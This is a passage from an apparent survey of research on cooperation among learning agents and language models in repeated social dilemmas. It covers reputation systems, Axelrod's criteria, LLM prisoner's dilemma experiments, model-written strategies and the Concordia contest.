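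The experiments used the donation game, with b = 0.5 and usually c = 0.3, and a version of Coins. They used three kinds of network: fully connected, small-world (mostly local links), and scale-free (a few agents have many more links than the rest). Each episode paired ten agents at random 50 times, so any two met five or six times on average.

To test COOPER with unfamiliar partners, Song and colleagues placed one COOPER agent among nine rule-based agents. COOPER learned its behavior by training with these agents, so they were not held out. Some of them defected on anyone whose reputation was not above 0.5, and on their own these agents would all have kept defecting. COOPER raised its reputation above 0.5 by cooperating, and they began to cooperate with it. When COOPER had many links, the good reputations it gave them spread, and they started cooperating with each other too. In a mixed group,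 COOPER defected slightly more on unconditional cooperators but did not exploit them fully, since news of this would have damaged its reputation.

Groups made up only of COOPER agents cooperated more than groups of standard learners, but the amount varied widely. The table gives results for the donation game on scale-free networks.

| Group | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 agents | 73% |
| 30 agents | 40% |
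| 60 agents | 34% |
| 10 agents that can misreport reputations | 47% |
| 10 agents that all start with the highest reputation | 38% |

Song and colleagues suspect that larger groups did worse because reputations took longer to spread. In Coins, the improvement over standard learners was only moderate.

On fully connected networks, the agents learned to lower a partner's score by about 1 after cooperating with it and to raise the score by about 1 after defecting against it. Two such agents cooperate at one meeting and defect at the next, earning an average of 0.1 points each, half of what they would earn by always cooperating.

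Song and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium, but their two-player worked example covers only one defection followed by a return to the rule. In that example, the agent alternates whatever its partner does. A partner that always defected would average 0.25 points, and one that always cooperated would lose 0.05. The agents had learned to take turns with each other, but under their rule they would not retaliate against an outsider who defects or reward one who cooperates.

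COOPER met its partners repeatedly, so it could rely partly on its own experience of them. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, tested a learner with and without repeated meetings. The learner models how others act and gossip, then calculates how a change in its own behaviour would affect their judgements and, eventually, its reward. It earned 99 per cent of the reference score for full cooperation when pairs met repeatedly, and 79 per cent when each pair met only once. In single meetings, it still used its partner's reputation to choose how to act, but its gossip no longer distinguished between partners.

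Standard learners settled on the same action regardless of a partner's reputation. The new learner wasn't nice in Axelrod's sense, though, because in a prisoner's dilemma with two partners using Stern Judging, it sometimes defected on partners in good standing to earn the 5 points.

### From pairs to populations

Each of Axelrod's properties has a counterpart in a population, but these counterparts require information that a pair of agents either gets from its own history or does not need.

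| Property | Counterpart among strangers | Information required |
|---|---|---|
| Niceness | Cooperating with anyone in good standing | The partner's reputation |
| Retaliation | Defecting on those in bad standing without losing one's own | The partner's reputation, known to the agent and to its observers |
| Forgiveness | Cooperating again with an offender who has helped a good player | The offender's later actions and the recipients' reputations |
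| Clarity | Acting so that observers can tell punishment from exploitation | A shared rule for judging, and records that mostly agree |

Of Axelrod's criteria, clarity changes the most between a pair and a population, because in a population observers as well as the partner have to understand an agent's response. Observers that don't understand it will punish the agent for punishing a defector. An agent that follows its designer's rule fairly can therefore look like a defector to observers that use a different rule.

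An agent that can choose its partners needs less information to retaliate. It can avoid a known defector without defecting, which adds no defection to its own record for others to misread. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents could do this only when it was their turn to choose. When a defector chose them, they had to either cooperate or defect and damage their own reputation.

Geng and colleagues' agents assume a partner is good when they cannot see its reputation. This is nice in Axelrod's sense, but it would let a defector start afresh under a new name. Treating newcomers with no record as bad closes this loophole but can prevent cooperation from starting. Under Staying, one of the eight rules, a bad player can recover only by cooperating with a good one, so if everyone starts out bad, nobody can earn a good reputation.

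## Language models as players

The agents described so far learned to play from payoffs. A large language model instead learns mainly by predicting text, including decades of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, and is then trained further to follow instructions. To test one, a researcher describes the rules and previous moves in a prompt, and the model replies with its next move, often with an explanation. The model's weights do not change during the game, so it can adapt to a partner only by using the history in the prompt.

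A language model may cooperate on its first move because it is reproducing published advice to play Tit for Tat, or because of how the researcher worded the prompt. It may also have a disposition to cooperate in many situations, including ones that look nothing like a textbook game. Of these explanations, the last gives the most reason to expect cooperation with unfamiliar partners outside the laboratory.

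### Telling recall from disposition

The simplest precaution is to rename the moves. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, labelling the two options with random letters such as J and F. This removes the words "cooperate" and "defect", but the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 still identify the game. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) also avoided the game's usual wording.

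*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 and its predecessor played the same games framed as different stories. The models cooperated more when the story was about friends sharing than they did with most of the other stories, so the payoffs alone did not determine their choices.

Researchers can also change the payoffs. Multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the choices of a player that maximises its expected points, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that it affects how much models cooperate. Making cooperation more rewarding does change the incentives, and GPT-4 defected less when cooperation paid more, as a calculating player would.

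*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) varied how long the game was likely to last. It ran seven tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs, six of them between two language models and ten classical strategies. The prompt stated the chance that the match would end after each round. Players that scored higher got more copies in the next phase. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

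| Chance of ending after each round | w | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Steady cooperation is the best reply to Tit for Tat only when w is above 2/3, so Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its behaviour where it should in theory. GPT-4o mini cooperated most where cooperation was least rewarded, and it had died out by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the uncertain ending limits the use of memorised play. The uncertain ending does rule out simply copying Tit for Tat, but the advice to defect in short games is also in the published literature, so a model could have memorised that too.

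Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, set the chance of another round at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and saw no clear effect on cooperation between fixed partners, which they say matches what Pal and colleagues found. With their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both stability thresholds are 1/2, so cooperation was worthwhile at all three values, and the lack of a clear effect doesn't necessarily mean the models failed to calculate.

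Instructions are harder to rule out, because every prompt contains some. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models to maximise their total score, and Tewolde and colleagues gave a similar instruction. Affonso gave models the rules and the history and asked for a choice, without stating a goal. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) warns that adding a sentence in praise of defection would probably bias the results heavily.

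The same model can behave very differently in different set-ups. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 85 per cent of its moves in the tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending, but on only 28.5 per cent in Affonso's experiment. Affonso's models knew that the game would last ten rounds, which gives a calculating player a reason to defect throughout. The labels, partners and instructions differed too, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

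Success in a tournament also doesn't show whether a model is recalling its training data or acting on a disposition. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that models matched or beat the best of 240 classical strategies. A model whose training data describes its opponents has some of the advantage that trained strategies had against opponents they had trained with.

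### Niceness

An early study, *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), suggested that language models are usually nice. The researchers had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They first checked that the models understood the prompt by asking about the rules, earlier moves and running totals, and the models answered most of these questions correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. In the games, all three models tended not to defect first.

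Random partners, however, make it easy for a model to avoid defecting first. A partner that defects 30 per cent of the time has a 66 per cent chance of defecting within three rounds, after which the model can no longer defect first. Defection is also the best reply to any partner that ignores the model's moves. Llama 3, which was uncooperative unless its partner always cooperated, may have been harsher with these partners than it would be with a responsive one.

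Newer models differ widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso measured cooperation in each round of ten games, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 99 to 100 per cent of first rounds and Gemini 3 Pro in 86.9 per cent, while GPT-5 Nano's rate was below 2.7 per cent in every round. The newest models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so small differences between them mean little.

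The cooperative models differed in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in round nine, but never in round ten, when its partner could no longer respond. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9 per cent of final rounds. Affonso suggests that Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake.

The fall from 99 to 57 per cent may be due more to the partners' moves than to a change in how Claude played. Claude played only against fixed strategies, some of which would have been defecting by round ten. Over the whole game, it cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a partner defected. At those rates, it would cooperate 57 per cent of the time in any round if 59 per cent of its partners had just cooperated, so it may have treated round ten like the others.

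Axelrod did not count defections in the last couple of moves when he classified programs as nice. Such defections matter more for an agent that meets each stranger only once, because its first round with a stranger is also its last.

A model that is nice in the prisoner's dilemma may not be nice in other games. Tewolde and colleagues also used the traveller's dilemma, in which two players choose a number from 2 to 5 and each gains by slightly undercutting the other, and a three-player public-goods game, in which each contribution helps the group but leaves the contributor worse off. In both games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round even when they would keep the same partners.

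Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models do better in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or common in training text. With fixed partners, the models achieved 77 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation in that game, compared with 36 per cent in the traveller's dilemma and 33 per cent in the public-goods game. But they achieved 89 per cent in a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns, so how well known a game is doesn't explain the differences by itself.

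### Retaliation and forgiveness

Payne and Alloui-Cros measured how often each model cooperated after each outcome. The next table compares a tournament of mostly classical strategies with one of mostly language models. In both, each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. Retaliation is again p(CC) − p(CD).

| Model | Most partners | p(CC) | p(CD) | p(DC) | p(DD) | Retaliation |
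|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Classical | 0.992 | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.089 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | Language models | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Classical | 0.992 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.083 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language models | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Language models | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 | 0.36 |

GPT-4o mini overlooked about 16 per cent of betrayals in one tournament and 47 per cent in the other. Both averages depend on the partners it faced, so neither measures a fixed trait.

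Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, was generous enough to be exploitable. If it kept these probabilities against a partner that always defected, it would cooperate in about half the rounds, and the partner would average 3.06 points, slightly more than it would get from mutual cooperation. Claude 3 Haiku might well have become harsher with such a partner, as GPT-4o mini's changing figures suggest.

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually kept defecting after a round in which they had defected on a cooperator. p(DC) alone does not show whether they were failing to forgive or exploiting their partner, and none of these studies reports inserting defections to find out.

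Comparisons with classical strategies can also mislead. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* that GPT-4, like Grim Trigger, always defected after its partner had defected once. Affonso likens the Gemini 3 models to Grim Trigger and Claude Opus 4.6 to Tit for Tat.

| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects |
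|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso calls the second column forgiveness, but Tit for Tat and Grim Trigger would both score zero on it. The two strategies differ in whether they resume cooperating after the partner does, and the first column doesn't separate those cases from ordinary mutual cooperation. Gemini 3 Flash's lower figure in the first column could come from continuing to defect after the partner has resumed cooperating, but defecting in the last of ten rounds would by itself lower a rate of 93 per cent to about 83.

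The table shows that GPT-5 Nano hardly responded to its partners. Llama 3.3 cooperated more after being betrayed, which gives a partner a reason to defect.

### Clarity

None of these experiments measured how well a partner could predict a language model's responses. Tewolde and colleagues came closest by having GPT-5.2 classify the reasons that models gave for their moves. Those reasons almost never included making a strategy easy for the partner to understand. An agent can be clear without intending to be, so this doesn't show that the models' strategies were unclear.

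However, clarity should be useful with language models as partners, because they often look for a pattern in an opponent's moves. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's sample, the models considered the opponent's behaviour or likely strategy in about three quarters of their explanations, and in some they identified a classical strategy by name.

Recall is a problem here too, because a model may find Tit for Tat easy to understand only because the strategy is famous. Researchers could pair models with Tit for Tat and with an equally simple, unnamed strategy, then compare how accurately the models predict each strategy's responses.

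### Strategies written by models

Models can also write a complete strategy before play begins. Willis and colleagues introduced this test in 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated it with four newer models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds.

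Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 agents, four with each attitude, in which higher-scoring attitudes tended to spread until one took over. If scores made no difference, the aggressive attitude would win a third of the time. The table shows how often it won in 500 runs.

| Model | Ordinary description | Disguised story | Ordinary description, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 24% |
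| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 14% |

The low figures in the first column measure how well the strategies performed, not what the model would choose to do, because the prompt told each model which attitude to write for. Zúñiga Bolívar interprets them as a cooperative bias in the models, but cooperative strategies have an advantage in long games anyway, because they earn about 3 points a round from each other.

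Disguising the game as a story, such as a trade negotiation, helped the aggressive strategies of all four models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it also reduced cooperative strategies' scores against each other from 3 points a round to 2.57. Recognising the game may help a model write strategies that cooperate well, or something may have gone wrong when the model translated its strategy from the story back into the game.

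Errors also helped the aggressive strategies. The error rate was high, at one move in ten, but the result suggests that many of the cooperative strategies recovered poorly from accidental defections.

### Single meetings and changing partners

People cooperate less when they keep changing partners, but some language models do not. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when the experimenters shuffled partners. A Qwen model cooperated in every round of both versions, and a Gemma model's cooperation rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent. A Phi model's rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent. These models may be willing to help strangers, or they may not have taken the change into account.

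In the single-round games in *CoopEval*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B almost always defected. GPT-4o, an older model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most games. Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile. The cooperation rates below are calculated from the models' average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, which is possible because each cooperative move takes 1 point from the player and gives 2 to the partner.

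| Arrangement | Approximate cooperation |
|---|---|
| Single round | 10% |
| Same partner, 80% chance of another round | 77% |
| New partner each round, with its recent record | 41% |
| The same, with the records of its past partners too | 36% |
| Option to let a mediator choose the move | 83% |
| Agreed payments that depend on the moves | 84% |

The standing rules described earlier require an agent to tell a justified defection from exploitation, and to do this it needs the records of past partners. The models did not use these records well. Across the four games, they even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

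Mediators and payments worked better when the agents had no history. An agent can let a mediator choose its move, and the mediator cooperates only if the other player has also handed over its move. This lets the agent cooperate with a stranger without risking exploitation. Both agents must trust the mediator, and someone must enforce the payments, but neither approach depends on the agents being nice or forgiving.

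A model may also cooperate with a stranger because it expects the stranger to choose as it does. Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. Cooperation between copies may therefore extend to strangers that seem to think as they do, but not to others.

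Reputations have had mixed success in donation games. Vallinder and Hughes applied selection to generations of agents, and according to Zúñiga Bolívar, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Those models date from 2024, and the order has not lasted in related tests. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four newer models Zúñiga Bolívar compared.

Larger populations may cooperate less. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tests Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in a public-goods game and two other group dilemmas. When simulated users copied the agents that earned most, large groups ended up mostly selfish in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in the public-goods game. The simulated users care only about payoffs, so the results probably overstate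 how fast real users would abandon cooperative agents.

### Whether reasoning lowers cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues recount two studies from 2025, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which found that models trained to reason at length cooperate less. But reasoning models usually differ from other models in many ways, so the best comparisons switch reasoning on and off in the same model.

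Extended thinking had little effect in those comparisons. In Affonso's cooperation games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 per cent of the time with it and 39.8 per cent without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5 per cent of the time with it and 28.5 per cent without it. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash defected in single rounds with or without extended thinking, and it earned almost exactly the same in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

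Reasoning can also lead models to cooperate when the incentives favour it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes a game in which five agents changed partners after every round and could gossip. A DeepSeek-V3.1 reasoning model calculated that defecting would gain it 1 point immediately but could lose it up to 5 points in each later round by damaging its reputation, so it cooperated.

Deliberation may still make exploitation more effective. Zúñiga Bolívar also asked the models to criticise and rewrite their strategies. The share of runs in which aggressive strategies took over then rose from 2 per cent to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only to 4 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini.

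### The Concordia contest

In all these experiments, the models were told exactly what their options and payoffs were. The Concordia contest, held at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, instead tested agents in conversations and stories, where they had to work out what cooperation would involve. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports the results for 25 teams.

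The contest had five kinds of situation:

- friends choosing a pub
- merchants haggling over prices
- workers deciding whether to strike
- villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with time to talk beforehand

Every agent used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote the surrounding program, which controlled the model's memory and prompts. They developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers tested them on 14 held-out scenarios with new partners, including some of the best rival entries. As in Melting Pot, an agent could be in the majority or a visitor among strangers.

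The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible score to the best. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline that tried to choose rationally. Scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or following conventions.

The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. In Axelrod's account, retaliation serves to discourage such behaviour, but here an agent might do so by talking. The organisers inferred these abilities from scores in labelled scenarios, so the result has the same weakness as the analysis of the Melting Pot contest.

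Agents also failed in ways that have no equivalent in Axelrod's tournaments. Some lost track of the task, made selfish decisions or did not follow the strategy in their own code. The organisers often blame the underlying model, which sometimes produced nothing relevant. Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones, which suggests they had overfitted their agents to familiar situations and partners. Rerunning the same programs with a stronger model would show how many of the failures came from Gemma 2 rather than the teams' designs.
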